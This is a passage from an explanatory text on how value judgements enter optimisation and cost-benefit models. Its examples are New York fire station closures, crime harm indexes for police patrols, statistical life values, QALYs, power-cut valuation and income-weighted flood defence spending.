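The last problem Laufer and colleagues describe arises when people treat an optimal decision as a justified one. They note that changing "minimise" to "maximise" makes the worst plan the optimal one, and argue that a modeller can make any decision optimal by choosing the right objective and limits. In the earlier ambulance example, parking crews by the motorway reached fewer calls in both the town and the villages than splitting them did. An official who wanted the motorway site anyway could add a rule that crews must wait within a mile of a junction.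 If no other site met the rule, the motorway plan would be optimal.

In 2016 Fred Benenson, a former head of data at the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, coined the word "mathwashing" for the use of terms like "algorithm" and "model" to cover up subjective choices. The word, modelled on "greenwashing", suggests an intention to mislead, but people can also convince themselves that a subjective choice was technical.

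The most famous dispute of this kind concerns New York's fire service. In 1969 the city and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its military work, set up an institute to study city services. Its analysts helped the fire department decide where to station its companies (crews with an engine or a ladder truck). They couldn't reliably estimate how many more people would die if a company arrived a minute later, so they relied heavily on travel time and distance. They found, for example, that the average distance to a fire is roughly proportional to the square root of the area per available company.

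Under that formula, closing one of sixteen companies in an area raises the average distance by about 3%, while closing one of four in an area of the same size raises it by about 15%. Closures therefore seem least harmful where stations are close together, and in New York many of these places were poor, crowded districts where fires were very common. Suppose one closure adds 20 seconds to each response in a district with 3,000 fires a year, and another adds 60 seconds in a district with 300. The first closure does less harm if we measure the delay to each fire, but more than three times as much if we measure the total delay, which is 60,000 seconds a year against 18,000.

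The city closed or moved some fire companies from 1972, and fires destroyed large parts of the South Bronx in the 1970s. In *A Plague on Your Houses* (1998), Deborah and Rodrick Wallace blamed the closures for much of the destruction and for the displacement and disease that followed, and treated the RAND models as a main cause. Joe Flood also criticised the models in *The Fires* (2010), but gave a large role to politics, including pressure to spare stations in influential neighbourhoods.

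The models' share of the blame remains uncertain. Fires had been increasing for years before the closures began, landlords were abandoning buildings, and the fiscal crisis of 1975 would have forced the city to make cuts by some method. Nobody can know how the decade would have gone if the stations had stayed open. The criticism of travel time as a measure doesn't depend on how much blame the models deserve, because officials could have asked in 1972 whether the city cared about the delay to an average fire or about the total harm from fires.

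### Value-laden does not mean biased

Even if values enter at so many points, it doesn't follow that every model is biased. A smoke alarm goes off when someone burns toast because its designers would rather have many false alarms than one missed fire. That is a value judgement, and hardly anyone objects to it. Laufer and colleagues themselves say they don't regard the choices in an optimisation as inevitably problematic. To show that a model is biased, a critic has to identify a particular choice and explain what is wrong with it.

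Johnson makes the more fundamental claim that no algorithm people use in the real world could be value-free, even if a superhuman engineer with no selfish interests built it. One of her reasons is inductive risk. The other comes from the philosopher Helen Longino, who denied that scientific virtues, such as simplicity, can be cleanly separated from social values. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 at the same dose for men and women. The trials hadn't allowed for average differences in metabolism, and some twenty years later researchers found that women were getting nearly twice as much as they should. Johnson argues that the simpler assumption, that there is one kind of patient, also carried the social assumption that the male body is the standard.

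The example only partly supports her argument. The dose was wrong as a matter of fact, so a researcher with no interest in equality could have found the mistake by testing the drug on enough women and comparing the results. Values help explain why nobody looked for the mistake, but correcting it required evidence rather than a change of values.

Sterkenburg makes a related objection in *Values in Machine Learning*. If "value-laden" means only that values were among the causes, the claim is trivial, because somebody's values led them to start the project and everything afterwards follows from that. He thinks it is more useful to ask what reasons engineers have for their choices. Some of those reasons concern how to learn accurately from data, and he thinks Johnson moves too quickly from the limits of evidence to the presence of social values. But he doesn't defend neutrality, and he accepts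 that engineers can't put principles for learning from data into practice without making some judgements that go beyond the pursuit of truth.

The two sides therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. Both can use sensitivity analysis, but critics of neutrality would vary many more things, including the target, the cut-off, the budget and the people whose losses count. An analyst can vary only the choices she has noticed, and the people downstream of the flood wall may be the first to notice that the model leaves them out.

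## Measuring harm: severity weights in police deployment

A police force that ranks places by their number of crimes is already using weights, because it gives a murder the same weight as a stolen milk bottle. This was standard practice until recently. *Crime volume and severity full report* (2018), by EMPAC, a policing research partnership in the English East Midlands, describes crime volume as the Home Office's main measure of how forces in England and Wales perform, despite efforts since the 1970s to measure severity instead.

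Officials now talk a lot about harm, but often don't quantify it. The research funder UKRI, in *How can we use the power of data to make streets safer?*, says the national crime map planned for 2030 will predict "high-harm crimes", and lists theft and anti-social behaviour alongside knife crime. If the map is to rank places by harm, someone will have to decide how many thefts equal a stabbing. A crime harm index sets that ratio by giving each type of offence a weight.

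### Days in prison as a unit

*The Cambridge Crime Harm Index* (Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud, 2016) presents the best-known British index. It weights each offence by the number of days in prison at its sentencing starting point. In England and Wales, these starting points are set in guidelines published by the Sentencing Council, a body of judges and other experts, and courts then adjust the sentence for the details of the case. The index uses the lowest starting point for an offender with no previous convictions.

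The starting point for a homicide sentence is 15 years, so homicide scores 5,475 days. Grievous bodily harm with intent (deliberately causing someone very serious injury) scores 1,460. A robbery scores 365, a burglary of a home 20 and a theft from a vehicle 2. Where the starting point is a fine, as with minor theft, the score is the number of days it would take to earn the fine at the minimum wage.

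These severity weights use the starting point for sentencing because they are meant to measure the crime rather than the offender. A murder does the same damage to the victim's family whether the killer has fifty convictions or none, but actual sentences depend on the offender's record and on whether they plead guilty. The maximum sentence also ignores the offender, but it reflects the rare worst case, so it would give the theft of a milk bottle the same weight as the most serious theft.

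The index also leaves out crimes that police or shop detectives discover for themselves. Thefts and minor drug possession discovered this way alone made up over 15% of recorded crime in 2012/13. Leaving out such crimes keeps the total from rising merely because officers search more people, and weakens the feedback loop between patrols and records.

Sherman and colleagues say an index needs to pass three tests. The democracy test requires the weights to come from a process that a democratic government has adopted for settling conflicting views. The reliability test requires the index to give the same result for the same level of harm in every place and year, and the cost test requires that a force can use it with practically no new money. They argue that sentencing guidelines pass all three, since Parliament set up the process, the starting points don't vary with the offender, and anyone with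 the published figures and a pocket calculator can work out the total.

In their view, each of the other candidates has a flaw. Victim surveys miss rare and very serious crimes, including homicide. Averages of actual sentences are costly to compile and change with news coverage. Detailed frameworks for assessing harm are too complicated for a police station to use.

The tests are meant to predict whether governments will adopt an index. Police officers in several countries had told the researchers that they couldn't use one openly until their government approved it. None of the tests directly checks the weights against what victims suffer.

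### Two areas, one patrol

Suppose a police force divides its patrol time between two areas in proportion to the crime in each. The offences in this example are invented, but the weights come from the Cambridge index.

| Offence | Weight in days | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from a vehicle | 2 | 300 | 20 |
| Burglary of a home | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Robbery | 365 | 0 | 2 |
| Grievous bodily harm with intent | 1,460 | 0 | 1 |
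| Total crimes | | 310 | 23 |
| Total harm in days | | 800 | 2,230 |

Allocating patrol time by crime count gives A 93% of it, because A has 310 of the 333 crimes. Allocating it by harm gives B 74%, because B has 2,230 of the 3,030 days. The index is appealing because most people would probably agree that a maimed victim and two robberies matter more than a great many broken car windows.

The result depends heavily on the smallest weight in the table. With the other weights unchanged, the areas would tie if a theft from a vehicle scored about seven days instead of two. A resident of A who has paid for three new car windows this year might well think seven days reflects the harm better.

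It also depends on one incident, an assault that accounts for 65% of B's harm. If the attacker had caught the victim on A's side of the boundary, A would have 2,260 days and B 770, and A would get 75% of the patrols. The index would measure past harm correctly in both cases, but one attack is weak evidence of where the next will happen. Sherman and colleagues suggest averaging over five years when a government uses harm to share out police funding. This steadies the figures but makes the map slower to reflect changes in where violence happens.

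### Ten years of falling crime

To show what weighting does to a national trend, Sherman and colleagues compared recorded crime in England and Wales in 2002/03 and 2011/12. The number of offences fell by 37%, from 5.15 million to 3.23 million, while harm fell by 21%. (The harm totals printed in the paper omit fraud and give a fall of 20.3%. With fraud, the total goes from 154.1 million days to 121.5 million, a fall of 21.2%.)

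The figures for individual offences in the tables explain the gap. Thefts from vehicles and criminal damage other than arson together fell by about 825,000 offences, 43% of the whole fall in the count. At two days each, they account for only 5% of the fall in harm. Over the same period, recorded rapes rose by 3,113. At 1,825 days each, they added 5.7 million days, more than three times the reduction from those thefts and damage.

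It would be accurate to say either that crime fell by more than a third or that the harm from it fell by about 21%. But the table counts only recorded rapes, and if part of the increase in them came from victims who would not have reported the crime in the past, harm fell by more than 21%.

### Sentences that courts actually pass

The Office for National Statistics (2016) published a rival measure, the Crime Severity Score, which uses the sentences that courts hand down. The statisticians considered the guidelines but found too many gaps in them to cover the detailed list of recorded offences. They calculate each weight as

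weight = (share sent to prison × average prison term) + (share given community orders × equivalent days) + (share fined × equivalent days)

Suppose courts sentence 100 people for some offence. Twenty go to prison for an average of 200 days. Fifty get a medium community order, which the statisticians count as 15 days. Thirty pay fines averaging £176, which the statisticians count as two days at £88 a day. The offence's weight is the average across all 100 people, 40 + 7.5 + 0.6, or about 48 days.

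Like the Cambridge team, the statisticians appeal to democracy. They call sentencing an objective measure of how society views different crimes, because it rests on legislation that Parliament passes on the public's behalf. The Police Foundation (2017), a think tank, noted that opinion seemed to be moving towards court sentencing as the most democratically "objective" basis for such weights. But the two sets of weights differ enough to reverse the ranking in the two-area example. The Crime Severity Score assigns 34 days to a theft from a vehicle, 438 to a burglary of a home, 746 to a robbery and 1,965 to grievous bodily harm with intent. With these weights, area A scores 14,580 and area B scores 4,137.

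| Measure | Share of patrols to A | Share of patrols to B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of crimes | 93% | 7% |
| Cambridge index | 26% | 74% |
| Crime Severity Score | 78% | 22% |

Under the Cambridge index, one grievous assault equals 730 thefts from vehicles. Under the Crime Severity Score it equals 58.

Ashby (2017), in *Comparing methods for measuring crime harm/severity*, applied both sets of weights to the crimes that police in England and Wales recorded in 2015/16. Home burglary made up 2.1% of all harm under the Cambridge weights and 16.1% under the statisticians', while drug trafficking made up 4.8% and 2.3% respectively. The West Midlands force area ranked third for harm per resident under one set of weights and seventeenth under the other. If the government had allocated a quarter of its police grant by harm, the choice of weights would have changed the West Midlands' funding by £21.3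 million, enough to pay for about 380 officers at Ashby's cost per officer.

Ashby suggests several reasons why actual sentences differ from starting points. Car thieves often reoffend, so a court is more likely to be sentencing someone with a record. Police deal with many minor shop thefts by fixed penalty, so the ones that reach court may be unusually serious. Guilty pleas earn a discount of up to a third, and people charged with some offences seem less willing than others to plead guilty. These are all reasons to prefer the guidelines. But he points out that guidelines can miss aggravation that is typical of an offence. Burglars who talk their way into a house nearly always pick vulnerable victims, and an average of real sentences will reflect that.

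On both measures, rape and violence with injury together make up the largest part of harm, at 60% and 43%. A force would reach the same decision with either index when choosing between those offences and shoplifting, but perhaps not when choosing between burglary and robbery. Ashby concludes that both indexes are better than a plain count and sees no reason to prefer one to the other.

The weights in a single index can vary with how finely an analyst divides the offences. Sherman and colleagues' demonstration gives every sexual assault a weight of 365 days. In Ashby's list, which uses weights that their team supplied, sexual assault on a male aged 13 or over has a weight of only 19 days. That category combines an offence for which sentencing starts at a community order with one for which it starts at two years in prison. Ashby used the lower figure, reasoning that less serious offences are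 usually more common.

### A loop through the courts

*The risk of negative feedback loops in some weighted measures of crime* (2024), a paper in *Crime Science*, describes another risk of using average sentences as weights. Studies in England and Wales have found that courts are more likely to imprison minority ethnic offenders than white offenders for drug offences, and one found the odds of prison to be more than twice as high. If courts punish one group more harshly, the average sentence goes up for the offences that members of that group are often convicted of. Those offences then count as more harmful in the index, and places where police record many of them get more patrols. The patrols find more offences, leading to more convictions, which feed into the next set of weights.

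The paper's main example is drug trafficking, whose weight in the Crime Severity Score rose from 513 in the original index to 667 in the latest version. (Ashby's list has 497 for the first edition.) Suppose one district records 30 trafficking offences and another records 24 robberies, and the weight for robbery stays at 746. Under the old trafficking weight, the robbery district ranks higher, with 17,904 days to 15,390. Under the new weight, the trafficking district ranks higher, with 20,010 days. If the trafficking district then gets extra patrols and they catch five more dealers, its score rises by another 3,335 days, even if drug dealing there has not increased.

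The rise in the weight from 513 to 667 doesn't by itself show bias. White men's share of adult men convicted of drug offences fell from 72% in 2015 to 67% in 2022. Even if courts gave minority offenders sentences twice as long for identical conduct, that change would raise the average sentence by only 4%, while the weight rose by 30%. Most of the increase probably has another source, and an obvious candidate in the paper is that sentences for drug offences have become much longer in general. Unequal sentencing could still have a large effect on the level of the weight. In the same hypothetical case, it would have made the 2015 weight 28% higher than if everyone got the shorter sentence.

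The paper describes a risk and does not document a police force where this feedback loop has occurred. It finds no evidence of the same problem in the Cambridge index, where a judge who is harsher on one group can't affect the weights. The guidelines could still set unduly high starting points for offences that courts associate with minorities, but the paper cites research for the Sentencing Council that found no evidence of this. It recommends tackling the disparities at their source and, in the meantime, keeping severity weights but taking more care over what forces use them for. A force could, for example, use the scores to choose places for prevention or treatment programmes.

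Excluding crimes that police discover for themselves would stop the extra five dealers from raising the district's score. It would not correct a weight that biased sentencing had already inflated. (The more general problem of using arrests as a proxy for crime comes up later.)

### Do sentences measure harm?

English courts sentence according to seriousness, which combines the harm an offence did or risked with the offender's culpability (how much they are to blame). Sherman and colleagues say they want to measure harm "independent of culpability". Using the sentencing starting point excludes the offender's record, but the definition of the offence already takes account of much of the blame.

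Deaths on the road are the clearest case. In the Cambridge weights that Ashby lists, causing death by dangerous driving scores 1,095 days and causing death by careless driving scores 3, although the victim dies in both cases. Causing death by careless driving therefore counts for slightly more than a theft from a car and less than a burglary. Attempted murder, which may leave nobody injured, scores 3,285. A force may have good reasons to spend more time on deliberate violence than on careless drivers, but those reasons concern wrongdoing or what police are for, not the amount of harm.

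Prison terms are also an odd scale for comparing the worst harms with lesser ones. On the Cambridge scale, one homicide equals fifteen robberies. Many people would think fifteen far too low, but a sentence can't last longer than a lifetime, and courts have to leave room between robbery and murder for other crimes. Other scales have very different ranges. Sherman and colleagues describe one based on Pennsylvania's gravity scores, which runs from 1 for a minor misdemeanour to 14 for murder. In an American survey published in 1985, the public rated the worst crimes more than 300 times as severe as the mildest. In the Cambridge index, homicide scores 5,475 times as much as a common assault. An analyst could test how robust a patrol plan is by running it with all three scales.

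Adding up offences one at a time also misses the effect of repetition on a victim. *The risk of negative feedback loops* makes this point about abuse by a partner, where repeated offences may do more harm together than the sum of the harm from each. Ten assaults without injury on the same woman score ten days, half as much as one burglary. The index can still help find dangerous households. Sherman and colleagues report a study of some 25,000 couples in Suffolk in which fewer than 2% accounted for 80% of the harm over six years. But a couple with a record of frequent minor assaults would rank low on the index, however frightened the victim is.

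Severity weights can't correct for unreported crimes, which add nothing to the total whatever their weight. Weighting can also make the problem worse. An unreported rape lowers a crime count by one but lowers the harm total by 1,825 days, about as much as 912 unreported thefts from vehicles. If women in one district report fewer rapes because they distrust the police, police using a harm map may send patrols away from that district even if it has more violence.

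Changes in recording have the same effect over time. In Nottinghamshire, the statisticians found that offences per resident rose by 5% in three years while the severity score rose by 30%. Inspectors had estimated in 2014 that forces were failing to record 19% of the crimes they should have, and better recording of violent and sexual offences would push up the severity score most. When the *Daily Mail* reported the new national figures as the hidden truth about serious crime, the Winton Centre's *Has serious crime really increased?* first questioned the reliability of the data.

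Hospital records can fill part of the gap, since people with stab wounds often need treatment even if they don't want to talk to the police. The Home Office used hospital admissions for injuries from sharp objects to choose which forces would get money to tackle serious violence in 2019. But the Police Foundation's *Donald Rumsfeld and Schrodinger's cat* (2017) warns that health data and victim surveys tend to arrive late and lack detail about particular places, which makes them hard to use for planning next week's patrols.

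How officers classify an offence also affects the score. In Sherman and colleagues' table, an assault causing actual bodily harm scores 20 days, so recording a serious wounding as actual bodily harm lowers the total by 1,440 days. They accept that a harm index could encourage such misclassification, but reply that grave offences are few enough for auditors to check cheaply.

Neither index counts harm that the police cause. Suppose two teams each prevent three robberies on a street, one by chatting to shopkeepers and the other by searching forty teenagers who have done nothing wrong. Both teams get the same score. Measuring the difference would require asking the people whom officers stop, and the answers may depend on who gets asked. Criminologists at the University of Hull studied hot-spot patrols in Humberside. Their survey results were positive overall, but views were often more negative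 and complex once they included groups that researchers seldom hear from. These findings are about opinions and don't measure how much harm the patrols did, but they suggest that a force relying on an average could overlook the residents whom patrols harm most.

### Who chose the weights?

The democracy test is meant to stop researchers from setting the weights themselves. Sherman and colleagues argue that once the law contains an official "price-list of harm", that list has a legitimacy no social science can match. This is some reason to prefer official weights to ones an analyst makes up. But Parliament asked the Sentencing Council how courts should punish people, not where police should patrol. A citizen could support a fine for breaking into cars, because she thinks prison makes young thieves worse, and still want officers on her street every night.

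The developers also have to fill gaps in the guidelines. Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *What is the Cambridge Crime Harm Index?* explains how they did this for the February 2026 update. Some new offences, such as those in the Online Safety Act 2023, had no guidelines, so the developers gave them weights taken from "near" offences. For hare coursing and some housing offences, they used preliminary guidelines, which may change. Someone other than Parliament has to decide which existing offence is near enough to a new one.

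Fines were harder to score. The three bands of fine have always scored one, two and three points, based on how many days of work at the minimum wage would pay them off. A calculation using the new minimum wage and a matching income gave 1.8, 3.6 and 5.4 days. The highest fines would then have scored about as much as community orders, which courts regard as more serious. The developers kept the old scores, partly to preserve that distinction and partly so that police forces wouldn't have to alter their databases.

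These are sensible reasons, and the centre publishes them, but a decision made partly for administrative convenience can still move officers between neighbourhoods. If a theft from a vehicle scored 3.6 instead of 2 in the two-area example, area A's share of patrol time would rise from 26% to 36%.

The same page describes an index for India that applies English sentencing weights to matching Indian offences. Its developers present it as a temporary substitute for an index based on Indian values or institutions, and under their own democracy test it could hardly be more than that. Police forces could also ask residents directly to set weights for patrols, but they would have to decide which residents to ask and how.

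### Harm-weighted patrols in the field

The most informative experiment took place in Southend-on-Sea, a town of about 183,000 people in Essex. In *Effects of One-a-Day Foot Patrols on Hot Spots of Serious Violence*, Basford, Sims and colleagues (2021) mapped a year of serious assaults, robberies and drug trafficking, weighted each offence by the Cambridge index, and picked 20 small areas. These areas covered 2.6% of the town and accounted for 41% of the mapped harm, but only 20% of the offences.

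They had to make several choices that the index doesn't determine. Like the force in Cambridgeshire, they left out domestic abuse, which patrols rarely see. They dropped clusters with fewer than four offences in the year, so that one serious assault wouldn't put a quiet street on the list. They also included drug trafficking, which made up about 8% of the harm on the map, although police usually discover much of it themselves and Sherman and colleagues say to leave such offences out.

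For 90 days in 2020, a random draw decided which areas would get a single foot patrol of 15 to 20 minutes that day. This gave 720 days with a patrol and 1,080 without, counting each area separately. Harm from serious street violence was 88.5% lower on patrol days, but this figure is based on only 6 offences on patrol days and 34 on the others. When the researchers excluded the most serious offences, harm was 72.5% lower on patrol days.

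The number of crimes visible from the street was 31% lower on patrol days, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Harm from these crimes was 35.6% lower, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11, meaning that a gap at least that large would occur about one time in nine if patrols had no effect). The harm estimate is less certain because a few serious offences account for much of the total. A force that judges its patrols by harm may therefore need a longer trial than one that counts crimes.

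Basford and colleagues compared patrols with no patrols in places they had already chosen by harm, so their results can't show whether choosing by crime count would have led to better or worse places. To test that, researchers would need to give some districts a harm map and others a count map. They would also need to agree beforehand whether to judge the result by harm or by count, since each map might do better on its own measure.

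The evidence for other uses of the index is weaker. The Metropolitan Police use it to rank suspects in cases of violence against women and girls, and by March 2025 the force had charged 126 of those suspects with 574 offences, according to the Cambridge centre. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of those charges the force would have brought without the ranking.

Patrols have also had less effect when used on a larger scale. The Home Office's *Hot spot policing in England and Wales, year ending March 2023* (2025) evaluates a programme that followed the Southend trial and another pilot, and paid 20 forces to patrol violent areas. In the first year, violence and robbery in those areas were 7% lower on patrol days than on other days. In the second year, the evaluators found no significant effect. They think the most likely reason is that forces carried out the patrols less well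 or less evenly, but they also consider whether regular patrols had started to deter crime on the other days, which would hide the benefit in a day-by-day comparison.

The evaluators had hoped to measure the effect on the most serious offences, such as homicide and crimes involving knives or guns. These were too rare for a meaningful analysis, so they counted all violence against the person and robbery together, and a homicide counted as one offence like any other.

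## Measuring welfare: money and life-years in infrastructure decisions

A crime harm index measures harm in days of prison. A council can use it to compare a robbery with a wounding, but not to decide whether to spend its next £1 million on patrols, a flood wall or a safer road junction, or whether any of them is worth that much. Welfare economists measure both costs and benefits in money, so an optimiser can subtract each project's costs from its benefits and rank a flood wall against a power line.

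### The case for a common unit

Suppose a government spends $2 million for each life it saves on the roads and $30 million for each life it saves on the railways, because two departments set their budgets separately. Moving $30 million from rail to roads would save fifteen lives on the roads and lose one on the railways. A planner would notice this only by measuring both programmes on the same scale. Counting lives is enough here, but if one project saves lives and another saves travelling time or protects homes from flooding, the planner needs an exchange rate between these benefits.

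Economists try to get that rate from the people affected. A person's willingness to pay for something is the most they would give up to have it. If the residents of a town would each pay £50 a year for fewer power cuts and £10 for smoother roads, a planner who spends the same money on the roads is putting his own priorities above theirs. Using willingness to pay is a good answer to the worry that analysts take over other people's decisions, because the weights come, at least in principle, from residents rather than from judges and sentencing experts, as they do in a crime harm index.

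HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, advises analysts in *The Green Book 2026* (2026) to start from market prices when finding these values. Where no market exists, they can infer a value from behaviour, for example by comparing the prices of similar houses near to and far from a park. They can also survey people about what they would pay, but the Treasury warns that the answers are often biased or inconsistent, and prefers evidence from behaviour where that evidence is robust.

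### Putting a price on risk

The most important of these values concerns the risk of death. Suppose repairing a junction would cut the yearly risk of dying there by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 drivers. The repair would prevent one death a year on average, though nobody could know whose. If each driver would pay $142 for the repair, together they would pay $14.2 million. Economists call this total the value of a statistical life.

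The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million in analyses of transport projects with a base year of 2025. The table in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), a page the department keeps up to date, starts at $9.1 million for 2012. The increase reflects higher prices and real incomes.

A rich driver would probably pay more than $142 for the repair and a poor one less, but the department uses the same value for everyone. British officials also average over representative samples of the population, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life-saving policy options* (2025). In both countries, then, officials have decided that ability to pay shouldn't affect how much a death counts, though they usually make no such adjustment when they value flood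 damage to a house.

Using one value for every life is a choice, and officials sometimes choose differently. In April 2024 the US consumer safety regulator adopted guidance that valued children's lives at twice the adult rate. It withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, a summary of the official notice. A cot safety rule that saved the same number of babies would therefore have had twice the calculated benefit in 2025 that it has now.

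The Treasury adds that its values for life and health are not meant for emergencies or rescues. They are meant for small changes in risk across a large population, and most people would spend far more than $142 each to rescue a driver already trapped in a car. A system that dispatches rescue boats would need a different basis for its weights.

### Life-years and disability

Counting statistical lives gives a death at 30 the same weight as a death at 80. Some economists think planners should count years of life instead, which can reverse the ranking of two projects. Suppose one road repair would prevent one death a year among people with 50 years left to live, and another would prevent three deaths a year among people with eight years left. Each year, the second repair would save three times as many lives as the first, but 24 years of life rather than 50.

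A quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, also accounts for health. Analysts multiply each year by a quality weight, which is 1 for full health and 0 for being dead. If a treatment raises a patient's quality weight from 0.5 to 0.7 for three years and then adds two years at 0.8, the gain is 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8, or 2.2 QALYs. The weights come from surveys about how people value different states of health.

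British government appraisals value a QALY at £70,000, as the Regulatory Policy Committee reports. NICE, which decides which medicines are good value for the National Health Service, uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000, up from a range of £20,000 to £30,000 before April 2026. A flood scheme that costs £50,000 per QALY would therefore look worthwhile, while a medicine with the same ratio would normally fail. The figures differ because the higher one is meant to reflect what a year of health is worth to people, while a health service with a fixed budget has to consider what other treatment it would give up. Politics also affects the threshold. NICE's chief executive said that the new range aims to support the life sciences industry and the wider economy, and that government should decide how much to spend on health.

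The quality weights can matter as much as the price. When researchers applied a newer set of weights to 11 published results for medicines that don't extend life, the cost per QALY rose by an average of 59%, although NICE warns that the sample is too small to generalise from. An increase of that size would raise a medicine's cost per QALY from £20,000 to £31,800 without any change in its price or in how patients feel.

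Disabled people have a more fundamental objection, which is that QALYs give less value to saving their lives. Suppose a flood wall could protect one of two residential homes, giving ten residents another ten years of life in either case. Residents of the first home are in full health, while those of the second have disabilities and the survey gives their state of health a weight of 0.7. Protecting the first home produces 100 QALYs and protecting the second produces 70, so an optimiser that maximises QALYs will protect the first and let the disabled residents drown. Many disabled people also rate their own lives more highly than members of the public do when they imagine being disabled.

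Economists reply that the weights measure what a treatment achieves and don't rank patients. If a disability had a weight of 1, preventing it would count as no benefit. One compromise is to count every added year of life as a full year for everybody and use quality weights only for improvements in health. Both walls would then score 100. But a drug that adds a year of severe pain would get the same credit for that year as one that adds a healthy year. The US Congress sided with the objectors in 2010, when it barred a federally funded research institute from using cost-per-QALY thresholds that discount a life because of disability. Planners who use a single value of a statistical life avoid the problem, but they need another scale to count injuries or illness.

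### The price of a power cut

Electricity planners use the value of lost load, the amount customers would pay to avoid losing a megawatt-hour of electricity or would accept as compensation for losing it. In 2013 the consultancy London Economics, working for the British government and the energy regulator, estimated it at about £7,000 to £12,000 for households and about £33,000 to £44,000 for small and medium-sized businesses. The weighted average for a winter peak was £16,940.

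This number helped decide how reliable the British grid should be. Officials estimated that an extra megawatt of backup capacity would cost about £47,000 a year. With lost electricity valued at roughly £17,000 per megawatt-hour, that capacity would pay for itself only if it prevented at least 2.8 hours of shortage a year. The government therefore set a standard of three hours of shortage a year. If customers had put twice the value on a lost megawatt-hour, the same calculation would have given about an hour and a half.

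The number can also determine who gets power back first. Suppose a storm brings down two lines, each carrying 3 megawatts, and there is one repair crew. Line A serves small businesses, which value a megawatt-hour at £38,000. Line B serves 10,000 households, which value it at £9,000. An hour's delay costs £114,000 on line A and £27,000 on line B, so if the objective is to minimise that cost, the crew goes to line A. If the objective were to reconnect the most customers, the crew would almost certainly go to line B.

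The £27,000 is £2.70 per home. That may be reasonable for a sleeping household, but it is absurd for one where somebody depends on a ventilator. If 40 homes on line B have such equipment, line B should come first when an hour without power adds more than £2,175 to the cost for each of those homes. The company cannot identify these homes from the average, so it needs a separate list. Britain's emergency code for planned power cuts partly addresses this problem with a constraint that exempts certain protected sites, such as major hospitals.

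London Economics also found that people would demand much more in compensation for a power cut than they would pay to avoid one. The British figure uses compensation. The choice between these measures depends partly on whether customers are entitled to a reliable supply or have to buy it as an extra, and a survey can't settle that. The compensation customers ask for also isn't limited by how much money they have, so it is less sensitive to poverty.

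### One wall, two districts

In another invented case, a government has money for one flood wall. It can protect district X, where the typical income is $120,000, and avoid $10 million of damage, or protect district Y, where the typical income is $40,000, and avoid $4 million. Either wall would cost the same. An optimiser that minimises total damage in dollars will choose X.

The difference may have little to do with the flood. If a metre of water ruins the ground floor of every house in both districts, X's losses will be larger because its houses and furniture cost more. Willingness to pay has the same problem, since it depends on people's wealth as well as their priorities. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) calls this a measurement bias. An extra dollar is worth more to a poorer person, so the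 same effect on a person's life is measured as fewer dollars if they are poor.

Distributional weights are meant to correct this. A common formula is

weight = (national median income / group's income)^ε

Suppose the national median is $80,000 and the exponent ε is 1.4. The weight is then 0.57 for X and 2.64 for Y. X's wall is worth $5.7 million and Y's $10.6 million, so Y's wall now ranks above X's.

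| Exponent ε | Worth of $1 in Y compared with $1 in X | District X | District Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | 1.0 times | $10.0m | $4.0m |
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | $8.2m | $5.7m |
| 1.0 | 3.0 times | $6.7m | $8.0m |
| 1.3 | 4.2 times | $5.9m | $9.8m |
| 1.4 | 4.7 times | $5.7m | $10.6m |
| 1.5 | 5.2 times | $5.4m | $11.3m |

Like ρ in the simulations of cash payments in Ethiopia, the exponent sets how quickly the value of a dollar falls as people get richer. At zero, a dollar is worth the same to everybody. At 1, it is worth three times as much to somebody with a third of the income, so a 10% rise in income helps rich and poor equally. Above 1, a 10% rise helps the poor more. The ranking changes at an exponent of about 0.83, because X's damage is 2.5 times as large as Y's, and 3 to the power 0.83 is 2.5. People who disagree about the wall can therefore ask whether a dollar is worth more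 than 2.5 times as much to a household in Y as to one in X.

Part of the answer is empirical. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting cites two published estimates of the exponent, 1.3 and 1.5. Both are well above 0.83, so a planner who accepts either will choose Y. But if Y's wall avoided only $2 million of damage, the ranking would change at an exponent of about 1.46, and the choice of district would depend on which estimate the planner used.

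If the exponent measures well-being alone, the weights are meant to maximise total well-being, but no estimate can establish that the government ought to do that. Someone who gives priority to the worst off might use a higher exponent. Someone who thinks flood defence should protect property in proportion to its value, perhaps because its owners pay tax on it, would use zero, as software does when it adds up losses without weighting them.

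Economists who oppose weights make a serious case that infrastructure planners should look for the largest total and leave redistribution to taxes and benefits. Suppose the government builds X's wall and takes $5 million from X's residents to give to Y's. X still gains $5 million instead of nothing, and Y gets $5 million instead of a wall worth $4 million, so both do better than if the government had built Y's wall. Blomquist, in *Advice on Guidance*, recommends basing the main estimates on conventional market values and showing the effects on particular groups separately, so that officials can see how much efficiency they would give up for a fairer distribution.

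The reply depends on somebody making the transfer. The team that runs a flood model usually has no power to tax X, and if nobody else makes the transfer, Y gets neither the wall nor the money. Weights can also fail to help the people they are meant to help. If most of Y's houses belong to landlords who live in X, a wall that raises rents may help the landlords more than the tenants, even though the formula uses the tenants' incomes. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) considers this kind of pass-through, in which a benefit in one market leads to effects in another.

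### Who gains when property sets the priorities

Property values affect the kind of protection a place gets as well as the amount. Suppose two districts each have 100 houses, and repeated floods would cost owners one and a half times the value of their homes over the coming decades. A wall costs $12 million in either district. The alternative is a buyout, in which the government buys and demolishes the houses.

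| | Houses worth $400,000 | Houses worth $70,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage avoided | $60m | $10.5m |
| Net benefit of a wall | $48m | −$1.5m |
| Net benefit of a buyout | $20m | $3.5m |

The richer district gets a wall and the poorer district's residents are moved, although the floods and the number of homes are the same. A buyout may suit some residents very well, but the calculation leaves out the loss of neighbours and schools, which is no smaller where houses are cheaper.

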